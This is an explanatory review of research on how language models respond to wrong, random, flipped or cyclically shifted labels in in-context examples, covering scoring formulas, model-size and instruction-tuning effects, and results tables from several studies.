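# How language models respond to wrong labels and buggy code in in-context examples

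## What in-context examples are and how a mistake in them can be read

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. It writes an answer by picking one, appending it to the passage and repeating. The passage the user supplies is called the prompt. A user can give the model a new task by putting a few solved cases in the prompt, followed by an unsolved one. This practice became common with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, and researchers call the ability behind it in-context learning. Each solved case, an input shown with its answer, is an in-context example.

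The solved cases used as in-context examples often come from a tired annotator, a badly sorted spreadsheet or a buggy program, so some of their answers are wrong. A model given these examples might still do the task correctly, follow the wrong answers as a rule, or produce work as poor as the examples.

A short prompt for sorting film reviews will serve as the example throughout:

```
Review: A joy from the first scene to the last.       Label: positive
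Review: I left after forty minutes.                   Label: negative
Review: Sharp script, superb cast.                    Label: positive
Review: Two hours of my life that I want back.        Label: negative
Review: Funny, warm and beautifully shot.             Label:
```

The prompt contains no instruction. The model only has to supply the next word, and the most likely next word is also the right answer, "positive". Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) defined in-context learning this way in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The user gives the model an instruction, some demonstrations or both, and the model completes further cases by predicting what comes next. They called a prompt with several examples few-shot (they typically used between 10 and 100), a prompt with one example one-shot, and a prompt with only an instruction zero-shot. The model's weights, which are the connection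 strengths set by training, don't change in any of these settings, so nothing the model picks up from one prompt carries over to the next. In fine-tuning, by contrast, developers adjust the weights on a set of examples, typically thousands of them.

Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a task from the examples or merely recognises one it saw in training. The difference hardly shows when the examples are correct, but it could matter a great deal when they are wrong. If the examples only help the model recognise that the task is sentiment, a wrong label need not do any harm. The model can still rely on its prior knowledge, meaning whatever it would answer from pretraining alone, including the ordinary sense of words like "positive". But a model that learns from the examples which labels go with which reviews will learn the errors too.

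A prompt can also describe the task directly. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) points out that most prompts today do this instead of demonstrating the task. For example, a user could put "Classify the sentiment of each review" above the list. This instruction is nearly redundant if the labels are correct, but if they are wrong, it contradicts the examples, and the model's answer then depends on which has more influence.

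### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Developers build a language model in stages, which may affect how it responds to a mistake in an in-context example. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, the first and largest stage is pre-training on huge amounts of varied data, which produces a base model. A base model continues the text it is given. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions of the same kind if a document containing that question would probably continue that way.

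In post-training, developers refine the base model by training it further on selected data or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The rewards come from human preferences or from automatic checks in subjects such as mathematics and code. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow instructions. A reasoning model has been trained to write out extended reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it answers.

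One model family can contain all of these. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe building both Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, and Olmo 3 Think, which writes a reasoning trace first, from the same base model. The categories can overlap. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and reasoning traces late in the base model's training, so a "base" model may have seen more than ordinary documents. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the user can switch reasoning on or off with each request, so the same weights can either answer directly or reason first.

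Post-training plausibly affects how a model responds to mistakes in its examples. A base model predicts the likely continuation, which after a list of wrong labels may well be another wrong label. Post-training favours answers that help the user, and repeating a mistake the user made by accident seldom helps them. This argument is not yet evidence, although models do differ in how they respond to systematically wrong labels.

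### Three readings of a mistake, and copying

The labels in the prompt can be wrong in several ways. One review out of four might have the wrong label. Every label might have been chosen at random, and such random labels carry no information about the reviews. Or the labels might be flipped, so that every favourable review is marked "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive". Flipped labels are the clearest case because every label is wrong, yet the labels still separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones perfectly. What label should the model then give "Funny, warm and beautifully shot"?

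On the intended-task reading, the wrong labels are a mistake, and the model does the task the user evidently had in mind, so the answer is still "positive". Almost any human helper would do the same with one bad label among many good ones. Even a complete flip of the labels can be accidental, for example if someone swaps two columns of a spreadsheet. If this reading is right, the model should give the same answers it would have given after correct examples, including the same errors. A model that misjudges certain sarcastic reviews after correct examples should also misjudge them after wrong ones.

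In the convention reading, the user wants the labels flipped. A company that searches reviews for complaints might mark each one it finds as "positive", as a laboratory does when it finds what it was testing for. Social scientists also encounter labels with unexpected meanings. They sort texts with codebooks, which list categories with written definitions, and the definitions can change while the category names stay the same. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) note in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* that names, definitions and examples normally all lead to the same answer, so high accuracy does not reveal which rule a model applies. If the convention reading is right, the model should consistently label favourable reviews "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive". It should still tell praise from blame as well as before and answer unrelated requests, such as a sum, correctly.

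The competence reading treats a mistake in the examples as evidence of the writer's skill. Training text comes from people of very unequal ability, and a good predictor has to allow for that. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, makes the argument with an imaginary encyclopedia in which each article has a single author and different contributors hold conflicting beliefs. To predict how an article continues, a model must infer from its opening what sort of author is writing, then continue as that author would. By the same reasoning, if writers differ in skill, a model would take bad labels as a sign of a bad annotator and go on to label badly.

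The competence reading predicts more errors of every kind, not only the kind shown in the examples. A careless annotator gets difficult reviews wrong more often than easy ones, sometimes misspells a label, and would probably get the sum wrong too. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's code model Codex, contains an early version of this prediction for programs, which is that a model trained to continue text will complete confused code with confused code and insecure code with insecure code, regardless of its ability. The competence reading applies only to a model that could do better, not to one that writes bad code because it lacks the ability. Under the paper's definition, a model is capable of a task if a different prompt or a little further training is enough to make it perform the task. A simple check is therefore to put correct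 examples back into the prompt and see whether the quality returns.

In all three readings, the model does something like interpreting the user, though "reading" is only shorthand for a pattern in its answers and implies nothing about its thoughts. Copying requires no interpretation. In its simplest form, the model finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and repeats what came next, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) write as [A][B] … [A] → [B] in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the model makes "sat on the mat" more probable. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models but still retrieves text by matching repeated sequences.

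A model that copies from its examples would repeat a wrong label when the new case has similar wording. Suppose that "I left after forty minutes" is labelled "positive" and the other labels are correct. If the new review is the same, or begins with the same words, the model would label it "positive" too. It would still label an unfavourable review in quite different words "negative". If the model instead read the wrong label as a convention, it would label both reviews "positive".

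A model's answers do not always reveal whether it is copying or following a convention. Olsson and colleagues also describe a looser kind of matching, in which the earlier passage need only resemble the current one. If any complaint matches any other complaint, copying from a list with flipped labels gives the same answers as following a convention. More than one reading can also be true at once. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, suggest that a model given poor code may both infer what the programmer is trying to do and learn the pattern of the programmer's errors, so its output would partly reflect the intended task and partly the mistakes.

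### How researchers score flipped labels

In the standard test, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, flip the labels of the examples in the prompt but still score the model's answers to new cases against the true labels. The scores are easy to misread because following the flipped labels lowers them. In a task with two equally common labels, guessing scores 50%. A model that ignores the flip keeps its usual score. One that follows the flip falls below 50%, and would score 0% if it judged every case correctly and followed the flip every time.

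Real models fall in between, and a little algebra helps. Let *a* be the share of reviews whose true sentiment the model can identify, and *f* the share on which it follows the flip, and assume for simplicity that the two are independent. The model matches the key when it identifies the sentiment and ignores the flip, or when it gets the sentiment wrong and then reverses its own error:

accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*f* = *a* − *f*(2*a* − 1)

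If *a* is 90%, the score falls from 90% when the model never follows the flip to 10% when it always does, and it is 50% when the model follows the flip half the time. But if *a* is 50%, the score is 50% for any *f*, and a model that answers "positive" to everything also scores 50%. A score near chance is therefore the least informative, because the model may be following the examples on some inputs and its prior knowledge on others, guessing, or repeating one label. Narrowing this down requires the model's score after correct examples, which gives an estimate of *a*.

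Confusion cannot produce scores well below chance. A model that gets nine in ten two-way questions wrong must be sensitive to the right answers. The same reasoning applies to whoever wrote the examples. An annotator who knows nothing about films would still get half the labels right by luck, so one who gets every label wrong is following a rule. Flipped labels are therefore a poor test of the competence reading, because they look like the work of someone systematic rather than unskilled.

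Using more than two labels makes it easier to tell whether a model is following the wrong examples or is confused by them. Halawi and colleagues shift every label one place around a cycle, as if articles about sport were labelled "business", business articles "politics" and political articles "sport". Given a new article about sport, a model that follows the examples answers "business", whereas a confused one should spread its errors across both "business" and "politics". The researchers compare how often the model picks the shifted label with the one time in three expected from guessing. Mishra and colleagues run a similar test with definitions instead of examples. They attach each written definition to the wrong category name and sort the answers into those that match the new definitions, those that match the original names, those that match neither and those that are not valid labels.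 They caution that a match shows which mapping fits an answer but not what in the prompt or training produced it, a limit that applies to all tests of this kind.

Whether a score is good also depends on what the user wanted. A model that scores 10% on flipped reviews gives the company that marks complaints as "positive" the label it wants nine times out of ten. For the user who swapped two columns by accident, the same answers are wrong nine times out of ten. A score of 90% would reverse both results. The test measures how strongly the examples pull the model away from its prior knowledge. Calling a low score "misled" or "adaptable" requires an assumption about what the user wanted, which the test doesn't include.

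Sometimes the prompt makes clear how the model should treat a mistake. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) includes a task called Resisting Correction, in which the model is told to repeat an input whose last sentence contains a typo, "prios" for "priors". The correct output keeps "prios", because the instruction was to repeat the input. A model that fixes the typo fails the task, even though a helpful editor would make the same change. If a prompt contains only film reviews with flipped labels and no instruction, it remains unclear what the user wanted.

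In code, there is usually less doubt about whether a model should copy what it sees in the examples. A user may well want it to copy an odd naming style from the surrounding functions, but hardly anyone wants a loop that stops one step too early, and tests can show whether the program works. Some code models write worse programs after buggy examples, and this is much harder to defend as following a convention.

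## Random labels and the set of possible answers

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that models mostly don't resort to guessing when the labels in their examples are random, even though random labels, unlike flipped ones, follow no rule from which a model could learn the task. They tested six models, from GPT-2 Large with 774 million parameters (or weights) to GPT-3 with 175 billion, on 16 classification tasks and 10 multiple-choice tasks, though the two largest models did only six of the 26. Each prompt held 16 examples, either with their correct labels or with every label replaced by a random draw from the allowed set. Random labels lowered the scores of nearly all the models by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

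When a task has two labels, a random label is right half the time, so Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 Large trained further on tasks presented as in-context examples, kept 92% of the benefit of having examples on classification tasks and all of it on multiple-choice tasks. GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points on classification tasks but still did better than with no examples.

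### What the examples supply

If correct labels add so little, the benefit of the examples must come from their other features. Min and colleagues tested these by changing them one at a time. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences from news articles lowered most models' scores by a further 3 to 16 points, so it helps if the examples are the same kind of text as the new case. When they removed the pairing of inputs with labels by listing only inputs or only labels, the models did about as badly as with no examples, or worse.

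In the third test, the researchers replaced the label words with random English words, so a sentence about company finances might be labeled "unanimity" or "wave" instead of "positive" or "neutral". With the usual, direct method, in which the model estimates how probable each label is after the input, performance fell by 5 to 16 points. It fell by at most 2 points with the channel method, in which the model estimates how probable the input is after each label. The drop was presumably smaller because the model never has to produce the label.

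Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a task from its examples or recognises one it already knows. These results favour recognition. The examples indicate the kind of text, the layout and the possible answers, and the model uses prior knowledge to match inputs to answers. Min and colleagues concluded that the models don't learn new tasks from their prompts, if learning means picking up which labels go with which inputs.

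Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, measured the same division of labour in four instruction-tuned models, including two versions of GPT-3.5. They compared each answer with and without five examples in the prompt. Some answers improved only because they became valid. A model that had called a review "neutral", when the task allowed only "positive" and "negative", now chose one of the two. Others were valid both times but changed, and the net gain from these is

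discrimination = (answers that went from wrong to right − answers that went from right to wrong) / all answers

Even with correct labels, discrimination was small and sometimes negative, because about as many answers got worse as got better. Most of the improvement came from answers becoming valid. Wrong labels reduced discrimination but hardly affected the number of answers that became valid, which explains why the total improvement changed so little.

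The pattern partly holds for audio. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) reports a test of two models that take sound as input, in which the researchers shuffled the labels among the example recordings. The models followed the required output format as well as they did with correct labels, and recognised emotions in speech about as accurately, but their transcriptions got noticeably worse. Transcription has no short list of possible answers, so a mislabelled example gives the model less correct information.

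### Large effects behind a small average

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that an average over many datasets can hide large losses on some of them. They varied the share of correct labels in the examples and fitted a straight line to the resulting accuracy:

*y* = β₀ + β₁*s*

Here *y* is the accuracy, *s* is the percentage of examples with correct labels, and β₁ is the slope, which they call sensitivity. Across 17 classification datasets, with GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, the slope averaged about 0.31 under the direct method. Going from all correct labels to all wrong ones therefore lowered accuracy by about 31 points. On individual datasets the slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815.

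Their other measure compares the loss from random labels with the total benefit of correctly labelled examples:

GLER = (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with no examples)

GLER stands for ground-truth label effect ratio, which Yoo and colleagues cap between 0 and 1. A GLER of 0 means that random labels help as much as correct ones, and 1 means that they give no benefit over having no examples. On a standard set of film reviews, GPT-NeoX scored 88.26% with correct labels, 84.93% with random ones and 74.54% with no examples, so its GLER is 3.33 / 13.72, or about 0.24. GPT-J scored 90.25%, 53.58% and 75.46% in the same three conditions. Its ratio would be about 2.5 without the cap, because it scored far lower with random labels than with no examples. Correct labels therefore mattered much more for GPT-J than for GPT-NeoX,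 although the two models are fairly similar.

The accuracy of GPT-J on five of the datasets shows how an average can mislead:

| Task | No examples | Correct labels | Random labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 75% | 90% | 54% | 64% |
| Financial news sentiment | 30% | 71% | 20% | 45% |
| Type of question | 22% | 49% | 28% | 30% |
| Pairs of medical questions | 50% | 51% | 50% | 51% |
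| Hate speech | 89% | 80% | 64% | 88% |

GPT-J does no better than guessing on the medical questions even with correct labels, so random labels can't lower its accuracy. Yoo and colleagues found that sensitivity to labels tended to be low on tasks like this, which the model could barely do even with correct examples. Averaging over many such tasks makes labels look unimportant.

On the hate speech dataset, much of the apparent sensitivity to wrong labels is a response to how common each label is in the prompt. The slope of 0.815 therefore overstates how much the model attends to which label goes with which input. About 89% of the test items have the same label, so always giving that label scores 89%. Shuffling the labels among the examples breaks their link with the inputs but keeps the proportions, and GPT-J did better with shuffled labels than with correct ones. Label proportions also explain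 roughly half of the loss on financial news. To control for them, Yoo and colleagues repeated the test on several imbalanced datasets with balanced examples. The average slope was still 0.19 for GPT-NeoX and 0.31 for GPT-J, so proportions don't account for all of the sensitivity.

They also compared five models from 1.5 billion to 175 billion parameters. Sensitivity to wrong labels rose with size up to about 6 billion parameters and then levelled off, while accuracy with correct labels kept rising. One might have expected sensitivity to fall with size, with larger models relying more on prior knowledge. A fuller description of the task in the prompt reduced sensitivity, and more examples increased it.

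Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, suggest further reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little harm. One is that accuracy can miss the harm. If random labels lower the probability of "positive" from 95% to 60%, the model still answers "positive" and its accuracy doesn't change. Kossen and colleagues therefore measured log likelihood, which depends on the probability the model gives the correct label. For the largest model they tested, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, random labels lowered log likelihood on all nine tasks. Another reason is that the harm grew with the number of examples, and Min and colleagues had mostly used 16.

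Models can also learn a new pairing of inputs and labels from examples. Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 models private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked who had written each one. No model could have seen these messages in training, but with labelled examples in the prompt, the models did significantly better than chance. This result is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that models never learn which labels go with which inputs.

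### Examples that resemble the new case

In most of these experiments the researchers picked the examples at random. In practice, developers often have a program search a large collection for the examples most similar to each new case, which usually improves accuracy. In *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, Margatina, Schick and colleagues (2023) tested whether such examples work even without correct labels, hoping to save the cost of annotation. Random labels significantly reduced accuracy on almost all the datasets, but made no difference on one, which asks whether one sentence follows from another.

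Margatina and colleagues did not run the same comparison with randomly picked examples in that test, but Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) did in *Z-ICL*. With GPT-J and three sets of reviews, the gap between correct and random labels was small for randomly picked examples and much larger for the examples nearest to the new case. When they put the new case itself among the examples with a wrong label, GPT-J repeated that label 74% of the time and GPT-NeoX 82% of the time. The same kind of model therefore copied labels on the same kind of task where labels had seemed to matter little when the examples were about something else.

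Relying on the labels of similar cases is reasonable because they are usually informative. To measure how informative, Mishra and colleagues assigned each political text the most common label among its nearest examples, without using a language model. This vote achieved 74 to 93% of the improvement that Mistral-7B got from seeing the same examples, on the two tasks where the examples helped most. Swapping two common labels on the retrieved examples lowered the score of the much larger Llama-3.3-70B from 0.81 to 0.43 on reports of political violence, even though the prompt still contained the correct written definitions. Both models are instruction-tuned, so the dependence on nearby labels isn't limited to the base models of 2022.

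### Eight examples with the same label

Random labels almost always include every possible answer. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested models on examples that left one out. The task was to read a short description, such as "barks, fetches sticks", and answer "dog" or "cat". All eight examples had the label "cat". Given descriptions of dogs, six base models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters ranked "dog" above "cat" at most 12% of the time, and four of them never did. Three of the models also did similar tasks on sentiment, temperature and size, and scored below 15% on each.

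This comparison is hard to interpret, partly because only one of the six models, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, did the dog-and-cat task well with a balanced mix of labels. It scored 86%, while the other five scored between 51 and 70%, and guessing gives 50%. A prompt in which every answer is "cat" is also decent evidence that the answer is always "cat", so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that anything has gone wrong.

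Small changes to the prompt had large effects. When seven of the eight labels were "cat", Qwen3 was right about 42% of the time, but when all eight were "cat", its accuracy fell to zero. In one test, placing one correct "dog" example immediately before the new case raised accuracy from 0 to 100%, while placing the same example at the start of the prompt made no difference.

Liu then replaced the labels with nonsense. When all eight examples were labeled "foo", the models gave "foo" more than 92% of the probability. When the labels varied among "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", those five words together received 42 to 67%, and "dog" received less than 0.2%. Liu concludes that models treat the labels in the examples as the complete list of permitted answers, and traces the effect to particular components of the network.

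The probability of "dog" should be compared with a baseline without examples. In a version of the task with four animals and no examples, the correct word also got a probability of 0.2% or less, although the models ranked it above the other three animals at least 80% of the time. Without examples, little in the prompt makes a one-word answer a likely continuation for a base model. Balanced examples raised the probability of the correct word to between 33 and 82%. The nonsense labels may therefore have failed to raise the probability of "dog" rather than lowered it.

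The four-animal task also shows that the labels in the prompt strongly favour certain answers, but a model can still answer with an unlisted word that is familiar and fits the pattern. When "dog" was missing from the labels but the other three animals were there, Pythia-1B got almost every dog wrong. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3 still answered "dog" correctly in 44% and 46% of cases, respectively.

The evidence comes from small base models giving one-word answers, with 20 to 100 test items per model in the main experiment. Two instruction-tuned models showed the effect when Liu gave them the bare text, but in the chat format they were trained on, the gap shrank to 18 points in one and reversed in the other. This evidence is too limited to predict the same collapse in a current frontier model.

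### What it means to ignore wrong labels

Random labels, like those Min and colleagues used, almost never trigger the collapse that Liu found, because the prompt nearly always contains both answers. If two labels are equally likely, the chance that all the labels in a prompt agree is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 128, for eight examples and 1 in 32,768 for 16. On Liu's four-animal task, accuracy was 45 to 73% with random labels and 0% when all the labels were the same.

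Random labels also contradict one another. For example, one enthusiastic review may be labeled "positive" and the next "negative". In a two-label task, the correct rule fits half the examples on average, and so does its reverse. A model that used every label would therefore have no evidence favoring either rule and would rely on its prior knowledge. It would then give the same answers as a model that ignored how the inputs and labels were paired. The small average loss is consistent with both kinds of model, so it doesn't establish that models disregard wrong labels.

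The results with random labels count against the competence reading, at least for this kind of task. An annotator who labels reviews at random shows no skill, so a model that matched this standard would fall to chance. Most of the models that Min and colleagues tested stayed close to their usual scores. GPT-J did fall almost to chance on the film reviews that Yoo and colleagues used, but it seems to have done so partly by repeating one label, whereas a careless annotator would more likely have given a mixture. Its macro-F1, a score that penalises neglecting a category, was 42. Guessing evenly between the two labels would give about 50, and always giving the same one about 33.

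## Flipped labels and model size

Unlike random labels, flipped labels give a model a consistent rule to follow. Wei and colleagues tested flipped labels on five families of models from OpenAI and Google. The larger models mostly followed the reversed rule and the smaller ones mostly didn't, so the researchers concluded that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges with size. Size seems to help, but their results and later ones suggest that a model's training and the number of examples matter at least as much.

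The study used seven classification tasks. Two concern sentiment, in film reviews and in financial news. In the others, the model judges whether a sentence is subjective or objective, what type of question something is, whether two questions are duplicates, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether a comment is hate speech. Each prompt held 16 examples per label, or 32 in a two-label task, and the researchers scored 100 new cases per dataset. A score of 50% on one dataset therefore has a standard error of 5 points, which is small enough to detect a reversal but too large to rank similar models.

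The researchers raised the share of flipped labels from 0 to 100%, leaving out the question-type task because it has six labels. Small models' scores stayed fairly flat and often didn't fall below chance even when every label was flipped. The average score of text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. If it had reversed every answer, it would have scored 9.7%, so by the formula given earlier it gave the flipped label in roughly 84% of cases. PaLM, a Google base model with versions of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, scored as low as 31%. GPT-3, also a base model, fell to chance but not clearly below it, even at 175 billion parameters.

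The result for text-davinci-002 fits the convention reading. Confusion would not explain a score so far below chance, and the model usually gave the label that matched the pattern in the examples. The small models' results fit the intended-task reading better, though these models may have failed to learn the reversed rule.

The effect of flipped labels also depended on the task. When the task was to classify sentences as subjective or objective, all the models, even the smallest, scored lower as more labels were flipped. Wei and colleagues couldn't explain this. Perhaps the words "subjective" and "objective" influence a model less strongly than "positive" and "negative" do, so the examples have less influence to override.

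### Labels with no meaning of their own

Removing the conflict with prior knowledge can show whether small models can learn a rule from examples at all. Wei and colleagues removed it by changing the labels so that, for instance, every negative review was labelled "foo" and every positive one "bar". These words carry no information about the task, so the model has to learn from the examples which word goes with which kind of review.

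Large models scored almost as well with the new labels as with ordinary ones, while small models' scores dropped much more. On some tasks only the largest models succeeded. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the two smaller versions of PaLM scored near chance and the largest scored well above it. On the same task and on hate speech detection, two smaller versions of Codex were near chance, and the largest, code-davinci-002, scored above 80%. Code-davinci-002 scored about the same whether the labels were nonsense words, numbers, letters or the names of fruit.

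On easy tasks, however, smaller models could learn the rule for meaningless labels and still fail to follow flipped ones. The clearest case is text-curie-001, a mid-sized model from the same family as text-davinci-002. It scored about 94% on film reviews labelled "foo" and "bar". With flipped labels, it followed the examples only about 20% of the time, a drop of 74 points. It could evidently learn which reviews get which label, so the ordinary meanings of "positive" and "negative" probably kept it from following the flipped labels.

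Other words in the prompt can have a similar effect. The examples normally had the neutral headings "Input" and "Output". When the researchers kept the meaningless labels but used headings that hinted at the task, such as "Review" and "Sentiment", the smallest Codex model did worse on all three datasets they tried, while the largest was relatively unaffected. They suggest that such words make a small model more likely to rely on prior knowledge instead of learning from the examples.

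### Size and ability

PaLM provides the best evidence that size matters, because Google trained its three versions on the same data and in the same way. The comparisons among OpenAI models are weaker evidence, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed the sizes of its Codex models or of InstructGPT, the family that includes text-davinci-002. Wei and colleagues therefore assumed their order by size.

GPT-3 is the obvious exception to a size effect. The researchers counted every version of GPT-3 as a small model, including the one with 175 billion parameters, because they all behaved like small models. But if behaviour decides which models count as large, the claim that large models behave differently is partly true by definition.

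GPT-3 may have looked unresponsive to flipped labels partly because it couldn't do some of the tasks. Even with correct examples, its largest version did no better than chance at identifying duplicate questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The best InstructGPT and Codex models scored above 80% on both. These two tasks would pull GPT-3's average towards chance even if it followed the flipped labels on the others. A more capable model starts with a higher score, so its score can drop further when labels are flipped. Comparing scores across models of different ability can therefore exaggerate the effect of size.

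Halawi and colleagues found large effects in much smaller base models. They shifted the labels around a cycle and gave up to 40 examples, or 20 for GPT-2 XL, whose prompts have to be shorter. These are the average scores over 14 datasets:

| Model | Parameters | Correct labels | Shifted labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 54.2% | 42.0% | 12.2 points |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 65.5% | 37.4% | 28.1 points |
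| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 61.7% | 45.2% | 16.5 points |

GPT-NeoX lost much less than GPT-J despite being larger, which suggests that size is not the main cause. GPT-NeoX was also less sensitive to wrong labels than GPT-J in experiments by Yoo and colleagues.

GPT-J seems to have followed the shifted labels at least in part, rather than merely becoming confused. On tasks with more than two labels, it chose the shifted label increasingly often as the number of examples grew, reaching twice the initial rate at 40 examples. But this doesn't make it comparable to text-davinci-002. Its average of 37.4% needn't mean that it reversed most of its answers, because more than half of the datasets have more than two labels, which puts chance below 50%.

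The scoring also differed. Wei and colleagues counted only the final answers, while Halawi and colleagues used calibrated accuracy, which corrects for a general preference for one label. In a two-label task, it counts the model as right when the correct label's probability is above its median across the dataset. Suppose a model answers "positive" to every review, but after flipped examples is less confident about favourable reviews than unfavourable ones. Ordinary scoring would give it 50% and miss the influence of the examples, while calibrated scoring would put it well below 50%. GPT-3's near-chance scores in Wei and colleagues' tests could conceal such an effect.

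### Instruction tuning and symbol tuning

Comparing models of the same size is a better test of whether size is decisive. Google made Flan-PaLM by training each version of PaLM further on a large collection of tasks phrased as instructions. Wei and colleagues found that no version of Flan-PaLM, even the one with 540 billion parameters, fell below chance when every label was flipped. On every dataset they compared, each version scored higher than the PaLM model of the same size, so it followed the flipped labels less. The extra training must have caused this difference, since the models were otherwise the same.

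Flan-PaLM could still learn from examples. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, it did better on average than PaLM, and the 8-billion-parameter version gained 9.6 points, nearly matching the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. Instruction tuning made the models better at learning new pairings of inputs and labels, but less likely to apply pairings that contradicted the labels' usual meanings.

Instruction tuning doesn't always have this result, since the instruction-tuned model text-davinci-002 reversed most of its answers. It isn't clear why. Wei and colleagues didn't compare the InstructGPT models with GPT-3, because they couldn't tell whether instruction tuning was the only difference between the two families.

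*Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Wei, Hou and colleagues, 2023), a second paper by many of the same researchers, offers a reason for Flan-PaLM's behaviour. Instruction tuning doesn't force a model to use the examples, because the instructions and the label words already reveal the task. The researchers therefore trained Flan-PaLM further on prompts that had no instructions and used arbitrary symbols in place of the labels. The prompts came from 22 datasets, and the symbols from a set of about 30,000 numbers, words and combinations of letters. None of the prompts contained flipped labels.

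The researchers also tested the models with flipped labels on new two-label tasks, with four examples per label. They flipped the answer key too, so a higher score means that the model follows the examples more often. Before symbol tuning, all the models scored far below chance. Symbol tuning, which is a short period of training, raised the average score by 26.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 points for the 62-billion-parameter model and 34.0 points for the largest, which is nearly 70 times the size of the smallest.

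Even so, the average scores after symbol tuning were not significantly better than guessing. The models no longer followed the labels' ordinary meaning, but on most tasks they didn't reliably follow the reversed rule either. They did follow it on a few datasets, including the one with sentences marked subjective or objective, where small models had also followed flipped labels in the earlier study.

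Symbol tuning lowered the smallest model's scores by 6 to 7 points on tasks with ordinary, correct labels, while the larger models improved slightly. Wei, Hou and colleagues suspect that the small model overfitted to the new training and lost some of its prior knowledge.

### An override rate of exactly zero

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight newer open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that a few examples cannot make models of this size adopt flipped labels. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model on every task. Under flipped examples, the paper defines this rate as

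override rate = P(answer = true label and answer = flipped label)

The flipped label always differs from the true one, so no answer can match both. The rate of answers matching both would be zero for any model, including one that followed the flipped labels perfectly, so it provides no evidence about what models can learn.

The accuracy figures in the same paper are informative. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, scored 92.5% on film reviews after eight correct examples and 47.4% after eight flipped ones. The other 52.6% of its answers matched the flipped labels. These are the film-review results for all eight models:

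| Model | 8 correct examples | 1 flipped | 2 flipped | 4 flipped | 8 flipped | Estimated share following the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, instruction-tuned | 84.2% | 84.0% | 79.2% | 73.5% | 66.9% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 90.7% | 76.1% | 71.7% | 68.0% | 55.8% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 90.7% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% | 81.6% | 11% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 91.8% | 87.3% | 87.0% | 80.7% | 60.9% | 37% |
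| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0% | 92.3% | 78.3% | 64.7% | 52.1% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 91.9% | 78.5% | 83.4% | 66.4% | 37.4% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5% | 86.6% | 76.4% | 68.6% | 47.4% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 93.1% | 90.1% | 85.0% | 73.0% | 63.0% | 35% |

The last column applies the earlier formula, using the score after eight correct examples to measure ability. These values are only a rough guide because the formula assumes that a model always either does the task or reverses its answer, and doesn't allow for confused answers.

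Size explains little of the variation. The 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 followed flipped labels less than both the smaller and the larger version. The base version of Llama 3.1 followed them more than the instruction-tuned version, which stayed closer to the true labels on six of the study's eight tasks. This agrees with the comparison between PaLM and Flan-PaLM. But the prompts may have contributed to the difference, because each contained an instruction that contradicts flipped examples, such as to classify the sentiment of a review as positive or negative. A model trained to follow instructions would presumably give that instruction more weight.

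The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1's score of 47.4% is too close to chance to show whether the model was confused, but Krishna Kumar also shifted the labels of news articles around a cycle of four topics. After eight such examples, the model gave the true topic 43.9% of the time and the shifted one 20.8%. The other two topics made up 35.3% of its answers, an average of nearly 18% each. The model chose the shifted topic only slightly more often than topics that nothing in the prompt supported, so on this task the examples seem mainly to have confused it.

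Eight examples are not many for learning a cycle of four topics. If the topics are equally common and the researcher draws the examples at random, about 38% of prompts contain no example of at least one topic. In those prompts, the model would have to work out part of the cycle from the rest. GPT-J, which showed more sign of following shifted labels, had up to 40 examples.

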